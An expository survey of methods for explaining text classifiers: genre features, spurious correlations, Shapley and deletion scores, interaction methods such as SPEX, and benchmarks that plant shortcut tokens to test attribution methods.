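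To test whether the features affect what the model writes, the researchers averaged the ten directions and added a multiple of the average to the activations while the model completed sentences such as "In my opinion, the movie was". GPT-4o-mini rated the completions from 0 (very informal) to 1 (very formal). In English, the average rating was 0.62 with the strongest push towards formal language and 0.17 with the strongest push towards informal language. With five sets of random features, it stayed between 0.42 and 0.44. The method also worked in six languages that were not used to find the features, including Japanese and Amharic. The ratings are rough, as their correlation with human judgements was 0.62 overall and only 0.37 for Russian.

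This steering experiment is evidence that the model predicts directly from the genre, since an informal setting makes informal words more likely. It does not show that the features change how the model interprets "fire". Testing that would require suppressing the features in "That movie was straight fire" and checking whether the model still predicted a favourable verdict.

The features may not track the word's sense. "Fire" tends to be slang in casual sentences, so a feature that detects casual sentences would also be more active on slang uses. Kialy and colleagues acknowledge that slang and literal uses can also differ in meaning, topic, emotion and social attitude. Testing literal uses in casual sentences and slang uses in formal ones would help separate these possibilities.

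### Newspaper genres and their usual topics

Direct prediction goes wrong when a model relies on something that usually accompanies the answer but doesn't determine it. In *Utilizing a Transparency-driven Environment toward Trusted Automatic Genre Classification*, Bilgin, Hollink and colleagues (2018) found that classifiers relied on topic in this way when sorting Dutch newspaper articles into eight genres, such as report, interview, column and op-ed.

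The most accurate classifiers used word frequencies rather than 38 hand-picked properties, such as the number of adjectives, direct quotes and first-person pronouns. But when journalism historians inspected the classifiers' weights, the words that distinguished columns from feature articles included "pepper", "telephone", "poem" and "stamp". Columnists often write about domestic life, but a column doesn't have to be about that. In one correctly classified report, chess words such as "defence", "round" and "draw" had high LIME scores.

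One interview was about politics and religion, so its topic suggested a different genre. The word-based classifiers called it an op-ed, and their explanations listed "god", "society" and "communists". A classifier based on the hand-picked properties recognised it as an interview from its quotes and pronouns. However, that classifier mistook a review for a background article, while the word-based classifiers identified it correctly.

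Training on equal numbers of articles from each genre reduced the reliance on topic but did not end it. This is expected, because most of the reports can still be about sport even when there are as many columns as reports.

The historians chose the least accurate of the nine classifiers because the reasons for its predictions matched their understanding of genre. Its results confirmed their hypotheses that reports and feature articles had gained ground between 1965 and 1985, but its counts were unreliable, because it overestimated the share of reports and op-eds and underestimated every other genre. Bilgin and colleagues inferred what the classifiers relied on only from weights and LIME scores. They did not replace the topic words to see whether the predictions changed.

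### What marks a genre of fiction

In *Looking for the Inner Music*, Hicke and Mimno (2025) trained language models to identify the author or genre of 20- to 50-word passages from novels. The five genres were fantasy, historical fiction, horror, mystery and science fiction. The two best models identified the genre correctly over 70% of the time. They were only about 2.5 times as accurate as random guessing on novels that were not in their training data, so part of their success must have come from recognising the novel.

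Hicke and Mimno studied attention, the weights that control how much each input token feeds into the answer, in one of these models, Flan-T5 XL. They compared the weights when the model had to give the correct answer with those when it had to give a wrong one. For genre answers, the tokens most typical of correct answers were mostly punctuation, word fragments and common words, especially "the". For author answers, proper nouns and topical words were more prominent. Hicke and Mimno suggest that an author has a fairly consistent vocabulary, whereas the many authors in a genre do not share one.

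The paper's own deletion tests cast doubt on the contrast. Removing all punctuation barely affected genre accuracy in the largest models, and sometimes improved it, although punctuation was prominent in the attention results. Masking the common words reduced accuracy, but slightly less than masking the same number of random words. A token can evidently receive attention without being necessary for the answer. Shapley values were also inconclusive, because they favoured rare words when averaged per occurrence and frequent words when summed over the texts. The paper's introduction even suggests that genre may depend on broad topical trends.

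The clearest result is that, when Hicke and Mimno shuffled the words, Flan-T5 XL did worse than a classifier that ignores word order. The model therefore relied heavily on how words combine, but this doesn't show that it had inferred the genre and reinterpreted the words. The tests also included only one unseen novel per genre, so they can't separate the style of a genre from the style of a particular book.

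### Whether a single word should predict the answer

Topic words are poor evidence of a newspaper genre, but it is harder to say which words are good evidence of anything. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strictest position. They argue that in a task that tests understanding of language, no single word should provide information about the answer, so that with two possible answers

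P(y = 1 | word i is present) = 0.5 for every word i

Even "amazing" should not predict a favourable review by itself, because it can occur with negation, metaphor or sarcasm. They accept that the word predicts praise in real reviews and that a practical classifier can use this. But they argue that the correlation reflects how often people use "amazing" in favourable reviews, so relying on it is not evidence that a model understands the reviews.

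They also explain why real data sets never meet this standard. Suppose the people who compile a data set discard some of the examples in which "amazing" appears in an unfavourable review, each with probability r. Among the remaining examples that contain the word, the share of favourable ones is

1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.1, the share is 52.6% instead of 50%. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove the bias, but makes it easier to detect. The test statistic for a word that occurs n times, with an observed share p, is

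z = (p − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

With 28,000 words to test and a strict correction for multiple testing, z has to reach about 5 to be significant. A share of 52.6% reaches that threshold once the word has occurred about 9,000 times (calculated from their formulas).

Gardner and colleagues applied this test, adjusted for three answers, to SNLI, a data set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Very many words failed, including ordinary ones such as "for", "to" and "near". When they then gave single words to a model trained on SNLI, words with high z values raised the probability of the associated answer by 8 to 15 percentage points more than words with low z values. The model had clearly learned the correlations, but one-word inputs don't show how much those correlations affect its answers when it reads full sentences.

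### Correlation and influence

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that a word's correlation with the answer and its influence on the answer are separate matters. He used a toy grammar for sentences such as "the pizza was delicious". Suppose half of the reviews are about pizza and half about sushi, and reviewers tend to prefer pizza. In his grammar, a setting α between −1 and 1 controls the preference, which gives

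P(favourable | "pizza") = (1 + α) / 2

If α is 0.6, then 80% of the sentences about pizza are favourable. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a sentence does not change its verdict. "Pizza" predicts the verdict without influencing it, and the prediction would fail among reviewers who prefer sushi. Wang and Culotta's *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* gives a similar example from film reviews, where "Spielberg" correlates with praise but does not express it.

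Influence without correlation is also possible. Suppose these four sentences are equally common:

| Sentence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The pizza was delicious | favourable |
| The pizza was greasy | unfavourable |
| The pizza wasn't delicious | unfavourable |
| The pizza wasn't greasy | favourable |

Each word occurs equally often with either verdict, so the data fully meet Gardner and colleagues' standard. But changing "delicious" to "greasy", or "was" to "wasn't", always reverses the verdict. "Wasn't" affects the verdict only by changing what the adjective contributes, so its effect is purely one of reinterpretation.

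Such a balance is very unlikely in real text. Favourable reviews would have to use negation exactly as often as unfavourable ones, and in exactly half of all sentences. Eisenstein concludes that almost every word will correlate with the answer, so deciding which correlations are harmful requires knowledge of the task. For instance, the verdict of a film review should not change with the names of the actors, even if those names predict it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that, in language tasks, correlated words that affect the answer are more common than those that don't, such as "Spielberg". Removing every word that predicts the answer would therefore discard much real evidence.

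Eisenstein has the stronger case. Gardner and colleagues themselves make an exception in another of their tasks, which is to decide whether a phrase belongs to the verb or the noun before it. A phrase with "of" after "have" almost never belongs to the verb, and they don't count that correlation as a flaw in the data.

Eisenstein's argument also explains why it matters in practice whether a model predicts directly from the genre or uses it to reinterpret words. How often people use an expression is likely to change from one kind of text to another, while the basic facts of the language stay much the same. A model that has learned how "wasn't" changes the meaning of "delicious" should still work on an unfamiliar genre, but one that has learned only that "wasn't" is common in complaints may not.

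Predicting directly from the genre can be justified. Film reviews in Turney's dataset were recommendations less often than reviews overall. If future reviews follow the same pattern, a classifier should start with lower odds that a film review is a recommendation.

### Which of two coinciding properties a classifier learns

If all the favourable training texts are forum posts and all the unfavourable ones are newspaper reviews, a classifier can fit the labels by learning either the genre or the verdict. We can tell which it learned only from texts where the two conflict, such as favourable newspaper reviews.

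For a simple classifier of activations, a short calculation gives the answer. Suppose the average activation vector is m + u + v for favourable forum posts and m − u − v for unfavourable newspaper reviews, where u represents the genre and v the verdict. The classifier assigns a text to the closer of the two averages, so it scores activations h by (h − m) · (u + v) and predicts "favourable" if the score is positive. An unfavourable forum post has activations near m + u − v, and its score is

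(u − v) · (u + v) = ‖u‖² − ‖v‖²

The classifier follows whichever property moves the activations further, even if the experimenter meant to teach it the other. If u has length 3 and v has length 2, the score is 9 − 4 = 5, and the classifier wrongly calls the post favourable. Similarly, the classifier of professors and nurses that Marks and colleagues repaired had followed gender more than profession.

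Adding conflicting examples to the training data helps. If a share q of the texts in each class have the opposite genre, the genre's part of the difference between the averages is multiplied by 1 − 2q. With the same lengths, and with u and v at right angles, the classifier labels the unfavourable forum post correctly when 9(1 − 2q) is less than 4, which means q must exceed about 28%. More flexible classifiers may need fewer such examples. The calculation assumes that the activations stay fixed, so it does not cover fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights and can make a property stronger or weaker.

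### Crossing genre with the answer

An experiment can separate direct prediction from reinterpretation if it includes every combination of genre and answer and varies each of them alone. For the concert example, it would have these steps:

1. Write favourable and unfavourable texts in both genres, about the same concerts, so that neither genre nor topic predicts the verdict.
2. Change the genre cues of each text but keep its verdict. If the predictions shift, the model is predicting directly from the genre.
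3. Change the verdict but keep the genre. If the predictions don't follow, the model is not doing the task.
4. In both genres, replace "sick" with a neutral word and record the change in log odds. If the change differs between the genres, the model is reinterpreting the word.

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls comparisons like step 2 invariance tests, because the change should not affect the answer, and those like step 3 sensitivity tests, because a minimal change should reverse it. Step 2 must leave out texts whose verdict depends on "sick". Moving such a text from a forum to a newspaper changes what the writer means, so a model that reinterprets the word correctly would fail the invariance test.

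An experimenter also has to change the genre cues together. In a text with ten comedy cues, removing one hardly affects the probability of comedy, so a model that relies heavily on genre could pass a test that changed only one cue. But the more words the experimenter changes, the harder it is to keep the topic and the verdict the same.

The same design can show whether a language model recognises a test or reacts only to its format. Test questions often include lettered options and instructions to give only the answer, and ordinary requests rarely do. A probe that separates the two may therefore have learned only the format. Checking this requires test questions phrased as ordinary requests and ordinary requests formatted like test questions. If the probe's output follows the format in both cases, it provides no evidence that the model recognises tests.

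If researchers have found an internal feature for the genre, they can turn it off and repeat step 4. If the model uses the feature only for direct prediction, its predictions for forum posts in general would change, but "sick" would contribute as much as before. If the model uses the feature for reinterpretation, "sick" would then contribute about the same amount in both genres. The German neuron suggests that a single feature can serve both purposes.

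## How credit is divided between a word and its context

When a model uses the context to reinterpret a word, part of its output depends on the word and the context together. A method that gives each word one number has to divide that joint effect between them. Suppose a model outputs +1 if a text contains "unpredictable" and a film cue such as "plot", −1 if it contains "unpredictable" and a car cue such as "steering", and 0 if either part is missing. (All calculations with this model are worked examples and don't come from the papers.)

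### One word and one cue

"Unpredictable plot" scores +1, and either word alone scores 0. Deleting either word lowers the output by 1, so each word gets a deletion score of 1, and the two scores add up to twice the output. The Shapley value averages what a word adds over the two orders in which the words can be added. A word adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so each word gets 0.5.

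Both methods give "plot" a positive score, although the word expresses no praise. It would contribute nothing to this model's output in "the plot was dull". The signs reverse in "unpredictable steering", where "steering" gets −0.5 although it expresses no criticism.

Averaged over equal numbers of film and car reviews, "unpredictable" has a Shapley value of 0, the same as a word that has no effect on the model's output. Averaging the absolute values gives 0.5, which shows that the word matters but not in which direction.

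The even split also depends on how a word's absence is defined. Suppose film and car reviews are equally common, every review contains the cue word for its genre, and 10% of each kind contain "unpredictable". If the value of a set of words is the model's average output given those words, "unpredictable" alone has a value of 0, because the film and car cases cancel. "Plot" alone has a value of 0.1, because one film review in ten contains "unpredictable". The Shapley values are then 0.45 for "unpredictable" and 0.55 for "plot", so "plot" gets more credit for the praise.

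### When any one of several cues is enough

Film reviews usually contain many film cues, so let the text contain k of them and let any one be enough. To find the Shapley values, add the words in a random order and ignore those that aren't cues or "unpredictable":

1. "Unpredictable" raises the output from 0 to 1 if at least one cue is already there, which means whenever it isn't the first of the k + 1 words. It comes first with probability 1/(k + 1), so its Shapley value is 1 − 1/(k + 1) = k/(k + 1).
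2. A cue raises the output only if "unpredictable" is already there and no other cue is. "Unpredictable" must therefore come first, with probability 1/(k + 1), and this cue must come second, with probability 1/k. Its Shapley value is 1/(k(k + 1)).

The k cues together get 1/(k + 1), so the scores add up to 1 as they should.

| Number of cues | "Unpredictable" | Each cue | All cues together | Output after deleting one cue | Output after deleting all cues |
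|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.011 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

The more clearly a text is about a film, the less credit its context gets, even though the prediction still depends entirely on that context. Deletion does worse, since with nine cues it gives "unpredictable" a score of 1 and every cue a score of 0. These scores add up exactly to the output, so checking the sum would not show that they leave out the context.

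If an analyst treats the nine cues as a single unit, they get 0.5 in total instead of 0.1, and "unpredictable" drops from 0.9 to 0.5, even though the model and the text are the same. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) treats such a shift as a defect and proposes measuring how much an explanation changes when redundant features are merged into one.

Agreement between methods does not guarantee that their scores are right. If the model computes u × [1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)…(1 − c₉)], where u is the input for "unpredictable" and c₁ to c₉ are the inputs for the cues, integrated gradients also give 0.9 to "unpredictable" and 0.011 to each cue. According to *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025), methods that obey the usual axioms tend to produce similar scores, so a second such method adds little independent evidence.

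Redundant cues also make rankings unstable. If "plot" and "screenplay" nearly always occur together, one training run may produce a network that relies on "plot" and another an equally accurate network that relies on "screenplay". *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) offers a proof that no ranking of such collinear features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking faithful to each network would reverse after retraining, and one that stayed the same would be wrong about one of the two networks.

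### Words that score without predicting the answer

A word can also earn a score by cancelling noise in another input. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. Suppose a verdict y is +1 or −1, and some reviewers are more effusive than others, whatever they think of the product. Let e be a reviewer's effusiveness. The review contains e exclamation marks and 2 + y + e enthusiastic words. A model can recover the verdict exactly:

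verdict = enthusiastic words − exclamation marks − 2

A favourable review with e = 4 has seven enthusiastic words and four exclamation marks. The words score +7 and the exclamation marks score −4 when measured against an empty text. Exclamation marks are equally common in favourable and unfavourable reviews, but someone who read the scores as evidence about reviewers would conclude that they go with complaints.

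*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) follows work by Haufe and colleagues (2014) and derives formulas for how popular explanation methods behave with two inputs and two classes. When the noise in the two inputs is correlated, most of the methods give non-zero importance to an input unrelated to the class.

The model above subtracts the exclamation marks and would make mistakes without them, so these scores are not simply errors. In Turney's terms, the exclamation marks are a contextual feature, as a genre cue can be. The −4 is accurate as a contribution to one prediction but misleading as information about the answer.

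### What complete and linear methods cannot guarantee

People often use attribution scores to guess how a model's output would change if the input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that scores from complete and linear methods, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, can be useless for this. A method is complete if its scores sum to the change in the model's output from the baseline. It is linear if, when features don't interact, each gets the score it would get alone.

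Their proof shows that a model can have any local behaviour combined with any score:

1. Choose how the output should respond to feature j near the input x, such as rising as the feature increases. Let the model depend on feature j alone.
2. Because the method is linear and complete, the score of feature j must equal f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline.
3. Change f far from x until that average produces whatever score you like. The behaviour near x stays the same.

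A model whose output rises and one whose output falls can therefore have identical scores. Bilodeau and colleagues judge a test for telling these models apart by its specificity and sensitivity, which are its chances of a correct answer on the least favourable model of each kind. If the test uses only the score, the two add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

The theorem requires inputs that vary continuously and a class of models flexible enough to bend in this way, which ordinary neural networks are. It therefore bears on integrated gradients applied to embeddings, but not directly on words that are simply present or absent. A smaller version of the problem is easy to construct for words. These three models all output 1 for "unpredictable plot" and 0 for an empty text:

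| What the model requires | Shapley value of each word | Output after deleting "plot" |
|---|---|---|
| Both words | 0.5 | 0 |
| Nothing (each word adds 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Either word | 0.5 | 1 |

A Shapley value of 0.5 for "plot" is compatible with the word being indispensable, half responsible or unnecessary.

The theorem concerns worst cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. The tasks were to determine whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets but not on the images. None of the data was text, so the experiments don't show how often the scores fail for words.

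They advise stating the question first and then querying the model directly. In one of their examples, detecting a model's sensitivity to ten continuous features with a success rate above 90% took about 20,000 runs. For a single word, two runs are enough to check whether removing it changes the output.

### Why transformers do not add up their words

Transformers pose another difficulty for additive explanations. In each layer, the attention mechanism takes a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens, with weights that sum to 1. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, used this to prove that a transformer cannot represent an additive model, except in trivial cases such as a constant output.

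Suppose each occurrence of "perfect" should add 1.5 to the log odds of a favourable verdict. An additive model with no constant gives 1.5 for "perfect", 3 for "perfect perfect" and 4.5 for "perfect perfect perfect". A transformer gives the same output for all three, because it averages identical vectors and their average doesn't depend on how many there are. Further layers don't help, because each one also averages identical vectors.

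The proof leaves out positional embeddings, which encode each token's position in a real transformer and could in principle let it count tokens. Leemann and colleagues therefore tested unmodified BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 models. They trained the models on texts generated from ten words with fixed weights, where the true log odds were the sum of the words' weights. The transformers' outputs hardly changed as "perfect" was repeated, while simpler, fully connected networks learned the sum fairly well. SHAP scores for BERT and GPT-2 overstated the contribution of "perfect" in short sequences and understated it in long ones, although its true contribution was always 1.5.

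The theorem is a good reason not to treat word scores from a transformer as estimates of fixed weights in the data. It is a weaker objection to using the scores to explain a single text, because it covers every sequence up to some length, and an additive formula could still approximate the model on the variants of one review.

As a replacement, Leemann and colleagues propose SLALOM, which gives each token a value v and a separate importance s. The log odds are a weighted average of the values:

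F = Σᵢ αᵢ vᵢ, with αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

A token's value is the output it would produce alone. Importance here means the token's weight relative to the other tokens in the text. Suppose "great" has value v = 2 and importance s = 3, and "the" has v = 0.5 and s = 0. Then "great" gets 95% of the weight, and "the great" scores 1.93. In a real film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so other words easily outweighed it.

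When up to ten tokens were deleted from a text, the more accurate version of SLALOM predicted the change in output with up to 70% less squared error than the next-best method. But on a test that depends only on how a method ranks the words, it matched SHAP. It took 3.8 seconds per text, compared with 3.9 for LIME and 11.6 for SHAP.

SLALOM doesn't solve the problem of "unpredictable plot", however. Each word alone produces 0, so SLALOM gives each a value of 0, and any weighted average of those values is 0 instead of 1. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that their scores apply to single tokens and don't cover the effects of phrases.

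### Deleting groups of words

The most direct remedy is to delete all the cues at once. In the nine-cue example, this takes one extra run and lowers the output from 1 to 0, which shows that the context is necessary.

It is hard to know which words belong together. A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs, and deleting any two of the nine cues would still leave seven. A blind search would have to test groups of nine, of which there are about 1.9 trillion. An analyst therefore needs a hypothesis about which words reveal the context, perhaps from a list of stable keywords like the ones Rönnqvist and colleagues compiled.

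Some methods instead group words by position, scoring whole paragraphs first and then dividing the important ones into sentences or words. This reduces the number of model runs, but it fails if the cues are spread over the whole text. If three paragraphs contain three cues each, deleting any one paragraph leaves six cues, and the context still appears not to matter.

Deletion also can't distinguish reinterpretation from direct prediction, because the favourable verdict would disappear in either case. Replacing the film cues with car cues is more informative. In this example, the replacement changes the output from +1 to −1 when "unpredictable" is present and leaves it at 0 when the word is absent, so the cues affect the output only through the word.

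### Scoring interactions

Another remedy is to stop dividing the joint effect and give it a score of its own. One can write the output for every selection of words as a sum of terms, each of which counts only if all the words in it are present:

f = Σ_S a(S) × (1 if every word in S is present, otherwise 0)

For "unpredictable plot", the only non-zero term is a("unpredictable", "plot") = 1. Each single word has a score of 0, which matches its effect when it appears alone.

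An internal feature active only for "unpredictable" in film reviews would give an equally simple account, since the whole +1 could be credited to it. Tracing that feature back to individual words would again raise the problem of how to divide the credit.

Computing every interaction is impractical for long texts. With 1,000 words there are about half a million pairs and 166 million triples. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid listing them by assuming that only a few interactions matter. Their method works in three steps:

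1. Choose a set of masks, each of which hides a different selection of words, using a pattern borrowed from error-correcting codes.
2. Run the model on every masked text.
3. Treat the outputs as a noisy message and decode it to find the few large interactions.

SPEX actually fits a related formula, a Fourier transform, because that formula is less sensitive to noise. The terms in the equation above can be calculated from the result.

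With Kang and colleagues' settings, a 1,000-word text needs roughly 38,000 runs of the model (calculated from their formula). They admit that this may be too many when each run is slow or costly. A follow-up, *ProxySPEX* (2025), aims to be more efficient.

On long inputs from film reviews and two collections of questions that require combining facts, SPEX reconstructed text models' outputs up to 20% more accurately than methods that score words one at a time. In the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", single-word methods gave positive scores to both "never" and "fails", while SPEX identified the double negative as a unit.

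In one variant of the trolley problem, the runaway trolley is heading away from five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini got it wrong 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

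For questions about Wikipedia articles, SPEX found interactions that better matched the sentences people had marked as necessary for the answer than those found by rival interaction methods. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotators had only listed the sentences, without specifying how they combine. The match is therefore evidence that SPEX finds the right sentences, but not that it correctly describes how they interact. The paper also notes that only a handful of data sets have been used for testing.

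Redundant cues are still a problem because they add many terms to the formula. With two film cues, the formula has three terms: +1 for "unpredictable" paired with each cue, and −1 for all three words together. The last term is negative because the cues duplicate each other. With nine cues, the formula has 511 non-zero terms, far too many for a reader to follow.

SPEX would probably leave out the cues. In its Fourier form, the nine-cue model has a constant and a term for "unpredictable", each close to 0.5 in size, and 1,022 other terms of about 0.001. Kang and colleagues measure accuracy by R² on randomly masked texts, where 1 is perfect. A random mask hides all nine cues only once in 512 times, so an explanation with just the two large terms, and therefore no cues, scores 0.996. For "unpredictable plot", which has one cue, the best additive explanation scores only 0.667. The standard test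 therefore reveals a missing interaction when there is one cue but not when there are nine.

### A score that discounts repetition

RISE, short for Redundancy-Insensitive Scoring of Explanation, takes a different approach and scores only what a piece of text adds to everything else. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, designed it for prompts that contain repeated instructions or overlapping documents. It divides the prompt into blocks C₁ to C_m and gives each one the score

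RISE(Cᵢ) = I(Cᵢ; T | all other blocks) / Σⱼ I(Cⱼ; T | all other blocks)

where T is the model's prediction and I is mutual information. A block gets no credit for information that the others already supply. If a safety instruction appears five times word for word, repeating it can't inflate its importance.

Sengupta and colleagues prove that their method gives exact duplicates zero credit, including the first copy. This conflicts with their aim, which they illustrate with a traveller who gets the same directions from two people and turns left. They want the first person to get the credit and the second almost none. Under their method, nine film cues that always occurred together would each score zero, and "unpredictable" would get all the credit, as with deletion.

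Scoring the nine cues as a group would solve this, and the paper includes a formula for groups, but the analyst would again have to know which words to group. RISE works on blocks of a prompt rather than single words, so applying it to genre cues goes beyond what the researchers tested.

RISE's measured advantages are modest. In a test with repeated and paraphrased text, its rankings had a stability of 0.31, compared with 0.81 for a method that removes parts of the input and 0.68 for one based on attention. This conflicts with the abstract's claim that RISE is more stable than removal-based methods. Sengupta and colleagues respond that they expect a lower figure because RISE is designed to move credit away from copies. On a measure of how far credit spreads over duplicates, where lower is better, RISE scored 0.50, which is better than the removal method's 0.73 but worse than the attention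 method's 0.29.

In a second test, with GPT-2, RISE clearly beat attention. But its reported figures and margins of error are identical to those for deleting one block at a time, so the test provides no evidence that RISE improves on deletion.

One advantage of RISE is that it takes little compute. It needs one estimate of conditional information per block, and it can work from stored activations and predictions without rerunning the model each time.

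### The case that word scores answer a narrower question

Defenders of word scores can reply that none of these scores is wrong. A deletion score of 0 for one of nine cues correctly measures the effect of removing that word alone. A Shapley value of 0.011 is the correct average change from including the cue when words are added in random order. Neither method is meant to measure what a word means, or what would happen if several words changed together.

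This defence works for deletion because people sometimes need to know what happens when a word is removed. For example, an editor can use the deletion score to check whether removing one word would change a classifier's output.

This argument is less convincing for Shapley values, since few people want to know a word's average effect over random orders. In practice, people read the score as an answer to some other question. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for clinical trials, which interpreted Shapley values near zero as meaning that a rule had no effect on patients' survival in the analysis. In the nine-cue example, someone who read the scores this way would conclude that none of the film cues had an effect, and therefore that the context had none.

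## What tests with known answers show about word scores

People usually take a high word score to mean that the word drove the prediction. This is hard to check on an ordinary model, because nobody knows what drove its predictions and the scoring methods disagree. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, show four methods applied to BERT's prediction for one sentence about a film. One method gave the name "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth gave it a middling score. A developer who suspected that the model relied on names wouldn't know which method to trust.

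Researchers can create a test with a known answer by planting a shortcut in the training data. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in that data but isn't what the task is about. If researchers confirm that the model relies on the shortcut, they know which words a good method should rank first.

### Planting a shortcut

Bastings and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Choose a rule that links certain tokens to the answer, using tokens that never occur in the data.
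2. Take random training texts, insert the tokens at random positions and set each label by the rule, whatever the text says. Adding these texts made each data set 20% larger.
3. Train one model on the enlarged data and another of the same design on the original data.
4. Test both on texts that all contain the shortcut. The model trained with the shortcut should get nearly every label right, and the other should do no better than chance.
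5. Score the words and calculate precision, the share of top-ranked words that are planted tokens. The top one counts if the rule uses one token, and the top two if it uses two.

The researchers tried three rules. Under the single-token rule, one token means label 0 and another means label 1. Under the token-in-context rule, those tokens decide the label only if a third token is also present. Under the ordered-pair rule, both tokens are present and whichever comes first decides the label. The token-in-context rule is the closest to "unpredictable plot", because a token's importance depends on whether the third token is present. For the two-token rules, they also put one of the tokens into some ordinary training texts without changing the label, so that neither token would be reliable alone.

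The texts were short film-review sentences, full film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. The models were BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a text one token at a time. Models trained with a shortcut labelled at least 99.7% of the shortcut texts correctly, compared with 50% for models trained without it. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 points on average.

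For the token-in-context rule, this check doesn't show whether the model used the context token. Every test text contained that token, so a model that ignored it would also have scored 100%. The model is unlikely to have ignored it, but only because the ordinary training texts contained misleading tokens.

### One planted word or two

The table gives precision averaged over the three data sets (calculated from the paper's figures). "Gradient length" is the length of the gradient vector for a word's embedding, so it has no sign. "Gradient × input" multiplies the gradient by the embedding and adds up the results. LIME used 3,000 variants of each text, and integrated gradients used a placeholder token as the baseline.

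| Model | Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| BERT | Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| LSTM | Gradient length | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| LSTM | LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
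| LSTM | Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |

Most methods that reliably found a single planted word did worse when the label depended on two words. On the LSTM, three methods had perfect precision for single tokens but only 0.60 to 0.87 for pairs. Gradient length found nearly every pair in BERT but was the worst method for the LSTM. A method that passes a test with single words, or with a different kind of network, may still miss a word whose importance depends on other words.

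A precision near 0.5 can mean that a method found one token of each pair and missed the other. Gradient length seems to have done this on the LSTM. In the Wikipedia comments, a reader had to go an average of 26 words down the gradient-length ranking to find both tokens of a token-in-context shortcut.

Small choices in how to compute a score had large effects. In BERT, integrated gradients had an average precision of 0.43 for single tokens with the all-zero baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for text, compared with 0.80 when the baseline was the placeholder token. Averaging the numbers in a word's gradient instead of taking the gradient's length lowered precision from 0.99 to about 0.4. Bastings and colleagues think such choices explain why Pezeshkpour and colleagues found only 12% to 13% of planted words in a similar test.

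Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that word scores don't reveal interactions, so even perfect precision would not show that a word's importance depended on context. The context in their test was also a single token, whereas a genre provides many weak cues.

Each figure comes from one training run, and the models are small by current standards and trained for a single task, so the numbers may not apply to a large language model answering a prompt. The procedure doesn't depend on the model's size. Xie and Al-Moubayed's 2026 test with edited sentences also succeeded for only some kinds of change, but it used GPT-2 Small, which is old and small too.

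### Sentences that differ only in gender

Planted tokens are unnatural, so another approach is to edit real sentences until only certain words can predict the label. *GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) takes 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of classic books and rewrites each in female, male and non-binary versions. "She touches the heart of her aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his uncle" or "They touch the heart of their parent's sibling". A classifier has to identify the version. In a harder variant, only the words for the subject change, so "aunt" stays in all three versions and the classifier has to work out whose gender determines the label.

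The measure is the share of a sentence's total score that falls on the changed words. The classifiers were right on about 99% to 100% of sentences in the easier variant and 90% to 99% in the harder one, depending on how much of BERT the researchers retrained. The word scores were much less accurate, and in the harder variant most methods put less than a quarter of the total on the changed words. The top three methods on BERT were integrated gradients, which did best, LIME, and a gradient-based version of SHAP. None of them matched a baseline that ignores the classifier and scores each word by its covariance with the label in the data.

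Part of the drop in the harder variant occurs because it has fewer changed words to find. In the example, spreading the score evenly over the seven words would put 43% of it on the changed words in the easier variant and 29% in the harder one. The drop therefore adds less evidence than it seems to that scores fail when a word's importance depends on other words.

This benchmark also defines importance differently from the tests with planted shortcuts. It treats words as important if they carry information about the label, whether or not they contributed to a prediction. A classifier might have to take "aunt" into account to discount it, as with the suppressor variables described earlier. A score for "aunt" would then be accurate about the classifier, but the benchmark would count it as an error. Wilming and colleagues accept that no method should be expected to do perfectly, because matching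 the data is only one purpose of an explanation.

The classifier's training also affected the scores. Retraining BERT's embeddings shifted more of the score to the gendered words, although accuracy in the easier variant rose only from 98.7% to 99.8%. A small network trained from scratch on these sentences did better still. Wilming and colleagues attribute the difference to gender stereotypes that BERT had learned from its original training text. In one sentence, the same method gave a high score to "she" for one classifier and to "Bella" for another. The high score for "Bella" would be correct if the second classifier relied on the name.

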